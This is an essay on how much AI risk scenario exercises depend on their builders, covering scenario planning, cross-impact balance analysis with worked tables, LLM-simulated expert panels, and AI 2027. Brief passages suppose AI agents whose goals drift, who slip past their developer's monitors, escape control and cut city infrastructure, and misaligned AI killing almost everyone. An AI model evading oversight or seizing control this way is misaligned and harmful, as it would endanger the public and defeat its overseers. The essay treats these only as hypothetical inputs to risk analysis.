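# How much the conclusions of AI risk scenarios depend on who builds them

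## What a scenario exercise is, and where its builders make choices

A scenario describes a course of future events that is presented as possible, but not always as likely. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, borrowed the word from Hollywood for his hypothetical stories about war, and the oil company Shell later developed scenarios into a business planning tool. Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, gathered 77 definitions and built a composite from the words that recurred most. In this composite, a scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future. It deals with forces outside the planners' control and belongs to a set of scenarios that differ in some way that matters. A story is plausible if someone can believe in its causes, even if it is unlikely to happen.

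People who work on AI strategy, meaning how governments and companies should prepare for much more capable AI, rely on scenarios partly because ordinary forecasting helps them so little. Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. But nobody can count how often humanity has come safely through the arrival of transformative AI, as Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI risk, points out. AI companies also use scenarios. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately working through what might follow a catastrophic AI event. OpenAI told her that it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable.

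### Three forms

Scenarios in AI strategy take three main forms. A single detailed narrative follows one course of events from start to finish. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) does this for a fictional company that builds superhuman AI. A set of contrasting futures presents several shorter stories side by side. *AI Scenarios 2030* (GO-Science, 2026), from the British government's science office, describes five futures ranging from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". A tabletop exercise is a facilitated session in which people respond to a scenario as it unfolds. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe one they ran at RAND, in which participants played the US president's security advisers during a cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

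A single narrative does not meet the last part of Spaniol and Rowland's definition, which requires scenarios to come in a set. People in the field still call it a scenario, and its builders make much the same choices as the builders of a set.

### One brief, two teams

Those choices are easiest to see in an invented case. Suppose a government gives the same brief to two equally competent teams, Team A and Team B, who do not talk to each other. The brief contains a question, a folder of evidence, and rules about length and deadline. The question is how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe by 2032, and what a government should do first.

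The two teams interpret the question differently before they look at any evidence. Team A takes "catastrophe" to mean more than a million deaths, while Team B also counts economic damage above $100 billion. Both readings are reasonable. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, includes both thresholds in its definition of large-scale misuse of AI, and meeting either one is enough. Team A then assumes that "a government" means the US government, which can regulate the leading AI companies directly. Team B has a mid-sized European state in mind.

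Published scenarios on nearly the same question differ just as widely in scope. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, describes what AI systems might be able to do by 2030. GO-Science's scenarios also run to 2030, but they cover jobs, security and relations between states as well. They leave out any action by the British government so that officials can test their own policies against each future.

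Each team next chooses the driving forces, the uncertain factors it expects to shape the outcome. Team A picks the speed at which AI takes over AI research, the difficulty of alignment (making an AI system share its developer's goals) and the rivalry between the United States and China. Team B picks the spread of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), the state of cyberdefence and the scale of job losses. Convergence Analysis says there is "no one correct or appropriate set" of such factors, because the right ones depend on the study's scope and methods.

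Two teams have explained in writing how they handled job losses. CFG started with 25 factors and cut them to nine, looking for ones that were neither too far up nor too far down the chain of causes. It dropped job losses because it saw them as largely a consequence of how autonomous AI systems become. GO-Science treated job losses as one part of AI adoption in 2023, then made them one of its six main uncertainties in the 2026 edition after comments from peer reviewers. Both decisions seem defensible, but a factor dropped at this stage can no longer distinguish one scenario from another and can only return as a detail within a scenario.

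Combining the factors produces far more futures than anyone could write up. CFG treated each of its nine factors as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and Convergence Analysis describes a study with 14 factors and more than 15 million combinations. Builders therefore have to use their judgement to decide which combinations to drop. CFG ruled out an arms race between the United States and China in a world where AI has not automated AI research, reasoning that governments would probably not make AI a security priority without the rapid gains that automation brings. This excludes one pairing of two factors while the other seven can still vary, so it removes 2⁷ = 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. An analyst who thinks fear alone could start an arms race would keep those combinations.

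CFG cut some futures for reasons other than plausibility. It left out the possibility that powerful open-weight models circulate without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the list had to stay manageable. CFG acknowledges that judgements of plausibility and relevance vary from person to person.

GO-Science chose its original 2023 scenarios partly by expert vote. It started with five factors that had two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. Tests of whether the extremes could coexist left 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Thirteen futures allow 1,287 sets of five, so another panel would have had plenty of room to choose differently.

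The OECD and British sets also differ over whether AI progress might stop. In the OECD set, Hobbs and colleagues include four futures, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. GO-Science includes futures in which progress slows, continues or takes off, but none in which it stalls, and one of its key findings is that capabilities will continue to increase. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the OECD set used information up to October 2025, GO-Science published in June 2026, and AI advanced a good deal in between. In the invented case, Team A discards every future in which progress slows, since it sees no route from there to a million deaths. Team B keeps one, and could cite GO-Science's "Open Frontier", in which progress slows and security measures still struggle to contain the harm.

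The builders then write the causal story that leads from the starting conditions to the end. In Team A's version, a leading company hands most of its research to AI agents in 2029. The agents' goals differ slightly from the company's, its monitors miss this, and by 2032 the agents have spread beyond anyone's control and shut down the power and water that large cities depend on. In Team B's version, criminals remove the safeguards from a downloaded model in 2030 and use it to attack banks and payment networks, and a financial panic causes most of the damage.

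Scenarios with identical starting conditions can end differently. CFG first assumed that the arms race in its scenario would end in acute conflict. Outside experts then argued that the rivals might settle into a long, guarded stand-off, and CFG wrote up both endings. It also notes that scheduling conflicts kept some key experts from taking part. With slightly different participants, acute conflict might well have remained the only ending.

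In the last step, the builders turn the story into a recommendation. Team A tells the government to put inspectors inside the leading AI companies. Team B tells it to pay for backup payment systems. Neither recommendation follows from the story alone, because several policies would have helped in each. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposes testing a policy by trying to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The group thinks many proposals run into difficulties at that point. The test probably exposes vague proposals, but whoever applies it still has to decide what counts as plausible, and Teams A and B already disagree about that.

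A team's earlier choices also constrain its recommendation more than it may notice. Convergence Analysis gives the example of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people at every intellectual task. Considering each question separately, most people concerned with risk would prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, and easy alignment to hard alignment. But if alignment turns out to be easy, the benefits of AGI might make five years better than 20. A team that built only futures with hard alignment has therefore partly committed itself to recommending delay before discussing any policy.

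### Builders, players and readers

The builder is the person or team that writes the scenario, but two other roles also affect the results. A player makes decisions inside a scenario that someone else wrote. A reader is the analyst who draws findings from a scenario or from the notes of an exercise. The builder of a written scenario is often also its first reader, so the two roles are easy to confuse.

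A tabletop exercise separates writing the scenario, playing it, and interpreting the results. At RAND, a research team wrote the rogue-agent scenario, groups of 10 to 16 players worked through it in two hours, and analysts who had watched used the notes to decide which issues had mattered most. Smith and colleagues report four runs, with different players and small changes to the scenario each time. Such repetition has become common. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026), a later report in the same series, draws on 26 games across two other scenarios.

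If a game is repeated with new players and group after group asks for the same thing, that is decent evidence about how people of that kind react to that scenario, but it is no evidence about the builders. Every group that plays the rogue-agent game meets rogue agents because the researchers put them there, and a hundred more runs could not show whether another research team would have chosen that crisis.

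In the invented case, suppose Team A turns its story into a game, plays it with 20 groups, and all 20 ask for inspectors inside AI companies. The government has learned only what people want when they face Team A's story. To test how much the findings depend on the builders, it would have to give the brief to more teams and let each write its own scenario. It could test the analysts' influence by giving several of them the same set of notes and having each write up the findings separately.

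### Four levels of agreement

Two exercises can be compared on at least four levels, and their teams could match on any of them while differing on the rest.

| Level | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Events described | AI agents escape a company's control | Criminals misuse a downloaded model |
| Likelihood or ranking | Loss of control is the likelier route | Criminal misuse is the likelier route |
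| Outcome | More than a million deaths | Financial collapse, few direct deaths |
| Recommendation | Inspectors inside AI companies | Backup payment systems |

The teams in the table differ throughout, but small changes would alter that. If both had recommended that the government first make companies report serious AI incidents within a day, they would agree on the recommendation and nothing else. A third team could accept Team A's events, odds and death toll but recommend close to the opposite, that the government fund its own companies so that a careful developer stays ahead. In CFG's arms race, the difference is in the outcome, as the same rivalry leads to war in one ending and a stand-off in the other.

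The likelihood row is often blank. GO-Science, CFG and the OECD authors all declined to say how probable their futures are. The builders of two such scenario sets could describe identical futures but hold opposite views about which one was coming, and readers couldn't tell from the documents.

### Agreement is not accuracy

A procedure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if that result is right. Suppose the government sends its brief to ten teams and all ten name a cyberattack as the main route to catastrophe. The procedure looks very reliable, but if an engineered virus then causes the catastrophe of 2032, all ten teams were wrong. Had nine teams named a cyberattack and one the virus, they would have agreed less, but one team would have been right.

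Teams can agree because they share evidence or advisers, even if their conclusions are wrong. The field of AI scenarios is small. The experts who commented on CFG's drafts included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Hobbs and Docherty, who co-wrote the OECD paper. Any similarities between the three works may partly result from this overlap.

When a question has only one right answer, as "what should a government do first?" does, disagreement between teams limits how many of them can be right. Suppose a share *p* of a large pool of teams gives the right answer. Two teams drawn at random are both right with probability *p*², and two right answers always match, so at least *p*² of pairs must agree. If only half of all pairs agree, *p* can be at most the square root of 0.5, or about 71%. If one pair in ten agrees, at most 32% of teams can be right, so a government that commissioned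 a single report would probably get a wrong one. High agreement doesn't show that the teams are right, since they could all give the same wrong answer.

The government could measure reliability this year by paying for more teams, but it has to wait until 2032 to check validity. Even then, the answer may not be clear. If the government acts on Team A's advice and no catastrophe follows, the advice may have worked, or the danger may never have existed.

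### The question, and where the views part

An experiment could in principle settle whether different teams, given the same question and evidence, would reach the same conclusions about AI risk. People who work with scenarios disagree about whether the conclusions should be the same.

Much of that dispute depends on what a scenario is for. Someone who treats it as a finding about the world will want a second team to be able to reproduce it, and will see a different result as a warning. Someone who uses it to make officials consider futures they don't already expect may welcome different results and worry if they are too similar. The two sides also differ on which parts of a scenario should agree across teams. A person can let the events vary freely and still insist that the advice should not depend on who wrote the scenario.

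They also disagree about whether plausibility is a property of a future or depends on who is judging it, and therefore about how much a written method can achieve. CFG published its steps in detail but said it was not presenting them as a universally replicable method. GO-Science wants its five futures to serve as a "shared baseline" across the British government. That would make departments' plans more consistent with one another, but it would not test whether another team would have produced the same baseline.

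## The view that scenarios should come out the same whoever builds them

The strongest demand that scenarios not depend on who writes them comes from environmental research, where scenarios often supply the inputs for computer models. A climate model requires figures for how many people will be alive in 2080 and what fuel they will burn, and those figures come from a story that somebody wrote. Lloyd and Schweizer (2014), in *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*, object that projections of the future climate therefore rest on "subjective ground". Other writers might have chosen different numbers, and the resulting temperature curve would have looked just as scientific.

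### Unstated assumptions

Many environmental researchers connect stories to models through an approach they call story and simulation. Writers, often working with stakeholders, write several storylines that cover a range of futures. Modellers turn the driving forces in each storyline into numbers, run their models and return the results so that the writers can revise. The two groups are then supposed to repeat the process. Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues (2020), in *Socio-technical energy scenarios*, compared 16 energy studies and noted that researchers often recommend this repetition but rarely do it.

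Joseph Alcamo, the environmental scientist whose account of the approach others usually cite, also identified two of its weaknesses, which *Bridging uncertainty concepts across narratives and simulations in environmental scenarios* (Pedde, Kok and colleagues, 2018) summarises. His "reproducibility problem" is that storyline writers don't state their assumptions or mental models (their informal pictures of what causes what), so outsiders can't find the premises they disagree with or rebuild the story themselves. His "conversion problem" is that words do not translate directly into numbers.

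The two problems overlap, because vague words can hide disagreement even among the people who chose them. Pedde and colleagues worked with groups of stakeholders who described trends in phrases such as a "high increase" in food imports. The researchers assumed that each person had a different but equally valid reading of a phrase, so they asked each one what range of numbers it meant. Members of an AI team may likewise agree on "rapid progress" without knowing that they mean different rates.

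The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has also acknowledged that storyline development is subjective (IPCC, 2007). It warned that richer storylines can have several equally plausible interpretations. For example, one reader may take "region" to mean a group of countries and another a single province. The IPCC thought such differences could profoundly affect local versions of a storyline and limit how reproducible and credible they are.

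A scenario is reproducible in a weak sense if others can retrace how its writers got from their beliefs to their story, and Alcamo's complaint is mainly that nobody can. In a stronger sense, it is reproducible if a separate team with the same brief would arrive at the same story. Documenting every step would satisfy Alcamo, but two teams could both do that and still produce quite different scenarios. Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, finds "reproducibility" a rather positivist word that may not suit scenario work, and prefers "traceability".

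### The case against intuition

On this view, writing the assumptions down would not be enough if people cannot reliably combine them in their heads. Herman Kahn thought that scenario writers should think hard about the problem, without formal techniques getting in the way. The social scientist Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle questions this in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (2023). Even ten factors have 90 possible influences on one another, since each can affect the other nine. In practice about half of those influences matter, which leaves some 45 to weigh at once, whereas psychological experiments suggest that people can handle about seven interacting elements, and probably fewer. If each factor can develop in three ways, there are also 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations to consider. Weimer-Jehle asks how many of these anyone can assess by reflection in the time available, and how many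 important futures go unnoticed.

He also draws on an old debate in psychology. In 1954 Paul Meehl asked whether experts or formulas make better predictions from case files, such as whether an offender will reoffend. The evidence has favoured the formulas, and Weimer-Jehle follows Vanessa Schweizer in treating scenario building as a similar task. He grants that human reasoning is deeper and more adaptable, and claims an advantage for mechanical reasoning only where many simple checks are worth more than a few deep ones.

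Psychologists in Meehl's debate could find out which offenders had committed another crime and score both methods against the record. Nobody can do that with a set of futures for 2032, most of which will never happen. The debate gives some reason to expect that a formula will apply people's judgements more consistently than a workshop would, but it can't show that the resulting scenarios are closer to the truth.

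In a more philosophical argument, Lloyd and Schweizer distinguish seven meanings of "objective" and conclude that scenario methods for climate assessments should satisfy all seven, because the assessments concern a real climate system that exists independently of anyone's opinion. The climate does exist independently of opinion, but this is less obviously true of energy policy in 2080 and most of what AI scenarios describe, which depend on decisions nobody has made yet.

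### A second look at the IPCC's scenarios

The best evidence that intuition leaves gaps comes from the IPCC's *Emissions Scenarios*, a report from 2000 with four main storylines that its builders treated as equally possible. One of them, A2, was a world of self-reliance and strong local identities, with a growing population and fragmented economic growth. Another, B1, was a world in which countries converge. The builders deliberately left out disasters, reasoning that emissions might be low in a collapsing economy and that people living through a collapse would have more urgent problems than greenhouse gases.

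Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, tested these four storylines with cross-impact balance (CIB), a formal method that scores how well the parts of a scenario fit together. They then used CIB to build a very large number of other combinations and rank them all. The four storylines varied widely in internal consistency, and futures with highly carbon-intensive development were underrepresented in the set. Kosow adds that several fully consistent scenarios were missing from it.

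If they are right, the IPCC's builders gave equal standing to stories of unequal quality and paid too little attention to a future that climate policymakers would have particularly wanted to see. People other than the builders also shaped the set. The builders had written two fossil-heavy groups of scenarios, one based on coal and the other on unconventional oil and gas, but the IPCC merged them in its Summary for Policymakers during the approval process.

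Schweizer and Kriegler's result also depends on who did the analysis, which is the problem they criticise, though the dependence is easier to see in their case. CIB needs a table of judgements about what influences what, and other analysts might have filled it in differently and found a different gap.

### How cross-impact balance works

Weimer-Jehle developed CIB in 2001 for a study of Europe's electricity markets. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) sets out its mathematics. Builders first choose descriptors, the uncertain factors that define a future, and give each one a few alternative states, such as "high" and "low". Experts then judge how strongly each state promotes or restricts each state of every other descriptor, usually on a scale from −3 to +3, and write down their reasons.

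To test a combination, an analyst takes one state of each descriptor and adds up the influences that every state receives from the chosen states of the other descriptors. The combination is consistent if no chosen state has a lower total than a rival state of the same descriptor. In symbols, for every descriptor *j* and every state *l* of that descriptor,

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

where zᵢ is the chosen state of descriptor *i*, and Cᵢⱼ(k, l) is the judged influence of state *k* of descriptor *i* on state *l* of descriptor *j*. The sign is "greater than or equal to", so a tie passes. Software repeats the test for every possible combination.

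Weimer-Jehle demonstrates this with five acquaintances, each of whom can agree with a statement, disagree or have no opinion. That gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, of which only two are consistent. In both, Tom and Ray hold matching opinions, although neither directly influences the other. A storyteller could easily miss that pattern. Real studies are much larger, typically with 10 to 20 descriptors that each have two to four states.

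The rule removes the effect of at least one difference between analysts. If someone adds a point to every influence score that one state has on the rival states of another descriptor, the list of consistent scenarios stays the same, because only the differences between those states' scores matter. Two experts can therefore get identical results even if one scores all of these influences higher by the same amount.

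CIB also treats doubtful combinations less strictly than a builder who rules them out. CFG, for example, excluded every scenario that had an arms race but no automated AI research. CIB would record the belief behind that decision as a negative score, which other influences, such as fear of a rival, could outweigh.

### One changed judgement

Suppose the government in the invented case gives Teams A and B the same three descriptors. Rivalry between the leading AI powers is high or low, AI progress is fast or slow, and oversight of AI developers is strong or weak. Team A thinks that rivalry speeds up progress and that both rivalry and fast progress weaken oversight. It fills in the table as follows, with each row showing how one state influences the others.

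| Influence of | High rivalry | Low rivalry | Fast progress | Slow progress | Strong oversight | Weak oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High rivalry | | | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Low rivalry | | | −1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Fast progress | +1 | −1 | | | −1 | +1 |
| Slow progress | −1 | +1 | | | +1 | −1 |
| Strong oversight | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | | |
| Weak oversight | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | | |

The combination of high rivalry, fast progress and weak oversight is consistent because none of its states scores lower than its alternative. Fast progress receives +2 from high rivalry and +1 from weak oversight, so it scores +3, while slow progress scores −3. High rivalry receives +1 from each of the other two states, so it scores +2, while low rivalry scores −2. Weak oversight also scores +2, and strong oversight scores −2.

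If strong oversight replaces weak oversight, the combination fails. High rivalry and fast progress each contribute −1 to strong oversight, giving it a total of −2, while weak oversight scores +2.

Team B fills in the same table and copies 22 of Team A's 24 entries. It believes that fast progress alarms people and provokes oversight, so it gives fast progress an influence of +2 on strong oversight and −2 on weak oversight. The next table shows the total for each chosen state. Because rival states always have opposite totals here, a combination is consistent if none of its totals is negative.

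| Combination (rivalry, progress, oversight) | Rivalry | Progress | Oversight, Team A | Oversight, Team B | Consistent for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, fast, weak | +2 | +3 | +2 | −1 | Team A |
| High, fast, strong | 0 | +1 | −2 | +1 | Team B |
| High, slow, weak | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| High, slow, strong | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Low, fast, weak | −2 | 0 | −1 | −4 | Neither |
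| Low, fast, strong | 0 | −2 | +1 | +4 | Neither |
| Low, slow, weak | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 | Neither |
| Low, slow, strong | +2 | +2 | +3 | +3 | Both |

Both teams keep the calm future with low rivalry, slow progress and strong oversight. Team A's other future is the worst of the eight, a fast race with weak oversight. Because Team B made one judgement differently, its other future is a fast race with strong oversight instead.

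The change could easily affect the advice too. Oversight is strong in both of Team B's futures, so an official who saw only those might conclude that strong oversight will develop without much help from the government. An official with Team A's list would see that oversight can fail, and that it fails when rivalry is high.

Team B's new future barely passes the consistency test. Fast progress raises rivalry by one point and strong oversight lowers it by one, so high and low rivalry tie at zero. Weimer-Jehle calls such a scenario marginally consistent. If his test rejected ties, Team B would have only the calm future left.

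### Traceable, but not the same

CIB makes judgements traceable but does not make them agree. Two teams that enter identical tables will get identical scenarios, since everything after that is arithmetic. This improves on storytelling, where two teams with the same beliefs can still write different stories. But teams have to use judgement to turn the evidence in a brief into a table. Weimer-Jehle lists the subjectivity that remains when experts supply their scores among the method's limitations, and he says that CIB studies mental models of reality rather than reality itself.

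The example also made comparison easier, because the government chose the descriptors. When Teams A and B chose their own driving forces, they had none in common. CIB would still have found consistent combinations for each team, but nobody could have compared the two tables entry by entry.

The test also works best for a future that has settled down, because it counts a combination as consistent only if the combination's own influences hold it in place. Kosow reports that researchers who study social transitions object that inconsistencies are often signs of change under way. AI risk scenarios are largely about such changes. A fast race with strong oversight is inconsistent in Team A's table, but it could still last for two dangerous years while the oversight breaks down.

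Defenders of formal methods can accept most of this and still reply that a visible disagreement is much more useful than a hidden one. In the original invented case, the two teams' stories differed in so many ways that an official could not have identified the central disagreement. Here the teams disagree on one point, whether fast progress provokes oversight or undermines it. The official can ask both teams for their reasons, or look at how regulators reacted when other technologies advanced quickly.

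The official can also find out how much the teams need to agree. If the influence of fast progress on strong oversight is zero or negative, only the race with weak oversight is consistent. At +1, both races are consistent, and at +2 or above, only the race with strong oversight is. The teams therefore only have to agree on whether the effect is strong enough to outweigh the pressure from rivalry, not on an exact number.

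This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, 

but it depends on builders publishing the disagreement, and they can easily bury it again. Weimer-Jehle describes several ways of dealing with experts who differ. One is to add their tables together, and another is to evaluate each table separately and compare the results. If the government adds Team A's table to Team B's, fast progress gives strong oversight +1 and high rivalry gives it −2, so weak oversight wins. The merged table produces exactly Team A's two futures. Team B had half the say, yet its race with strong oversight has vanished. Separate evaluation would have shown both races, and an official would have known that the experts were split. Whether stricter rules would bring the experts' judgements closer together in the first place is a matter for experiments.

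### Two projects in practice

Kosow studied how traceable CIB scenarios are for the people who use them. She followed two projects that combined CIB with computer models. One was a demonstration for Germany's federal environment agency about Germany in 2030, and the other produced scenarios for Lima's water supply in 2040. She observed the work, read the documents and conducted 32 interviews with modellers, scenario experts, members of the groups that built the scenarios and outside stakeholders.

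In both projects, people could easily trace which future developments the builders had considered. They had much more trouble understanding how those developments were meant to influence one another, why each scenario combined the states it did, and why the builders had picked that particular set of scenarios. Outsiders and people without training in the method found this especially hard, and even some members of the scenario groups had only a rough idea of how CIB worked. This is a serious weakness because the method is built on those influences, and the dispute in the worked example was entirely about them. *The best of both worlds* (Kosow, 2016) concludes that people need to understand CIB before they can trace how its scenarios were made.

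Her findings on consistency were more positive. The scenarios that came straight out of the CIB software were internally consistent, as expected when the test is used correctly. In Lima, most of that consistency survived when people turned the scenarios into storylines and model inputs. But the match between words and numbers was partly superficial, because the assumptions about influences were again hidden in the finished versions. After the formal step, the Lima team also deliberately abandoned the CIB structure for one of its four scenarios to keep the support of the group that had helped to build them, so the builders' preferences influenced the result again.

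Kosow's critical findings are more persuasive because she worked at the same institute at the University of Stuttgart as Weimer-Jehle. She examined whether people could follow the work, not whether they could repeat it, so her study can't show whether another team would have produced similar scenarios for Lima.

### Simulating the experts

Repeating a CIB study with new experts would be the natural test, but few projects have the resources to do it. With 15 descriptors and three states for each, the experts would have to fill in a second table of 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 entries.

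Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, propose to give the job to a language model. They had one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five experts on Germany's energy transition, whose specialities ranged from regulation to public behaviour. They told the simulated experts to argue and not to converge too quickly, but to end with one agreed answer on each item. The panel chose 15 descriptors with three states each, filled in the whole table, and rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5. Further simulated panels then selected one pathway to 2050 and turned it into numbers for energy models. Anyone can look up the reasons given for a score in the full transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words. This largely answers Alcamo's complaint about unstated assumptions, although the reason stated in a transcript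 may not be what produced the score.

Ross and Ross also tested how much small errors in the table would change the scenarios. They ran 10,000 simulations in which they randomly altered the scores, with larger changes where the panel had been less confident. They also added random shocks to the influences and recorded which futures still appeared.

This tests the effect of errors around one panel's opinion, not what a second panel would think. When the panel has very high confidence in a score, the random changes have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Teams A and B differ by three points on a single entry, 15 times as much, and each might be very confident. A second panel could also choose different descriptors, which adding noise to the first panel's table would not reveal. Ross and Ross report neither a repeat panel nor a comparison with human experts. They point out that parallel runs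 would take little extra effort and that different models could play the different experts. Either change would come closer to testing how much the builder matters, though five experts played by a single model are hardly independent.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed on how well simulated experts stand in for real ones. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) used language models to imitate the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the group's responses and revise. One task was to estimate someone's chance of successfully developing malware with help from AI systems of varying ability. Two human panels had already answered the question. Estimates from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, differed from one human panel's by an average of 5 percentage points, less than the two human panels differed from each other. On the hardest disagreement, though, the simulated panels gave 51–61% where the humans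 had given 30–39%.

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models and a group of human professionals rated the same cybersecurity scenarios. The models broadly followed the same pattern as the senior and specialist experts, but their average ratings were lower on every question. A shift like that would matter less in CIB if it applied equally to rival states, since only the gaps between their scores count. But if the models underrated the influences that lead towards danger, their ratings could remove the worst futures from the list, possibly every time someone ran the panel.

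## The view that scenarios need not agree

Many people who build scenarios would not mind if a second team, given the same brief, wrote something quite different. Some wrote their scenarios to make managers or officials think harder, and never meant them as findings. Others mean theirs as findings, put their names to them, and expect events to show who was right. Someone can accept one of these defences of disagreement and reject the other.

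### Scenarios as aids to thought

The older defence comes from business. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack's planning group at Shell gave the company's managers several scenarios. In one, oil-producing states restricted supply, and in another, growth continued without a crisis. When the oil embargo came in 1973, Shell's leaders had already worked through a disruption of that kind, without anyone needing to persuade them that it was the most likely future.

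*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) summarises how planners in this tradition judge their scenarios. Each scenario must be plausible, though planners don't rank the set by likelihood, and it must be relevant to the decisions of the organisation it is written for. It must also challenge what that organisation expects. Kees van der Heijden, another Shell planner, took this to mean presenting a new viewpoint on the issues. The scenarios in a set must also differ in structure, rather than being variations on one another.

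By these standards, a second team that repeats the first adds very little. Suppose most people overlook one important future, and each team has a 20% chance of including it. If ten teams work independently, the chance that at least one of them includes it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If all ten produce the same set of scenarios, the chance stays at 20%.

Convergence Analysis makes a similar case for AI. It cites a forecasting tournament in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters debated the risk of extinction for months without reaching agreement. A government that waited for such people to agree might never plan, but planners can look for work that is worth doing in several futures. Anthropic, for example, considers optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard AI safety will be. It wants better ways to measure how safe a system is, partly because they would help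 in all three. Developers can use them to show that a system is safe if safety is easy, or to help convince everyone else if safety is close to impossible. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, published two contrasting AI futures to widen the range people consider, without prescribing either.

If the aim is coverage, a set of scenarios can be checked afterwards against what happened. Abdelwahed and colleagues did this for scenarios that a program generated from written rules. Six countries form 15 pairs, each either at war or not, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. Starting from the countries' relations on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, the program produced eight narratives. The set included all three wars that broke out among those countries over the next five years. A second set, on the Suez Canal, included the blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from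 the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024. This was an easier test than a planner in 2021 would have faced, because the paper came out in 2026, when the researchers already knew which wars had happened.

The evidence is weaker for ordinary workshops. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, research on whether scenario planning counters tunnel vision is mixed. Shell's success does not settle the question either, because companies that prepared for the wrong crisis are less likely to be written about.

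Ten scenarios can differ and still cover the possible futures poorly. For example, ten teams could disagree about which company builds the first superhuman AI while all assuming that progress never stalls. The 89% figure also depends on the teams being independent, but AI scenario builders often share advisers.

### From futures to advice

This defence works for the futures themselves, but much less well for the recommendations that people draw from them. In the invented case, suppose Team A writes three futures that all begin inside a leading AI company, and Team B writes three that all begin with a downloaded model. Company inspectors help in all of Team A's futures, and backup payment systems help in all of Team B's. Each team can truthfully tell the government that its advice holds up across all of its scenarios, but only because it left out futures that begin differently.

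Practitioners can fairly reply that this is an argument for commissioning more sets of scenarios. An official who saw all six futures could pay for both measures, or look for a third that helps in every case. Some builders, including GO-Science, also leave policy to the officials.

The reply works as long as the government has the resources to prepare for every scenario. Convergence Analysis admits that most strategies will succeed in some scenarios and fail in others, and that planners will then have to decide which scenarios are likelier. Planners who do this are forecasting. If Team A thinks its scenarios are likelier than Team B's and Team B thinks the reverse, they can't both be right, and saying that the scenarios were never meant as predictions no longer resolves the disagreement.

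The defence is also weaker when one set of scenarios becomes official. Ten sets from ten teams show a government a wider range of possibilities, but GO-Science's "shared baseline" gives every department the same five futures and the same omissions. Its supporters can answer, probably correctly, that departments need a common starting point, and that five stated futures are better than the single unstated one each department would otherwise assume. But a baseline defines what officials need to plan for, so it is reasonable to ask whether another team would have chosen the same futures.

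### Scenarios as signed forecasts

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* for a different purpose. Their stated goal was "predictive accuracy", and they said the scenario was not a recommendation. They wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then each later period until they reached an ending, without aiming for any particular one. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people.

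In the first ending written for *AI 2027*, companies keep racing, and in 2030 misaligned AI kills almost everyone. The team added a more hopeful branch later. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they had tried to write a good ending that gave people more than two or three months to solve alignment, but could not make the geopolitics realistic. He considered that valuable to learn, and it may be, but it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty came from real geopolitics and how much from four writers' assumptions about governments.

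Lifland said the authors tried to describe what they thought most likely on the main points, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement. They filled in the rest with specifics they knew were improbable. He recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals the AIs in the story develop.

The argument for writing specific scenarios, even if they conflict, is that a vague scenario can never turn out wrong. If ten teams each publish dated, specific forecasts, readers learn how far informed people differ and can see years later whose reasoning held up. Pressing the teams to agree beforehand would lose both kinds of information.

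In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay that described the coming years one at a time. *AI 2027* credits it with predicting that models would reason in written steps, that they would improve by using more computing power on each answer, that training runs would cost $100 million, and that the United States would impose sweeping controls on chip exports. It also concedes that the essay got many things wrong. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote *AI 2027* in livelier prose, said in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the essay could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Alexander was hardly a neutral judge, but the predictions listed here are specific and came true.

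### Bets, prizes and rival scenarios

According to AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the team tried to encourage disagreement by offering $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the authors' minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. They named three existing works that would have qualified, including *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, and also invited bets.

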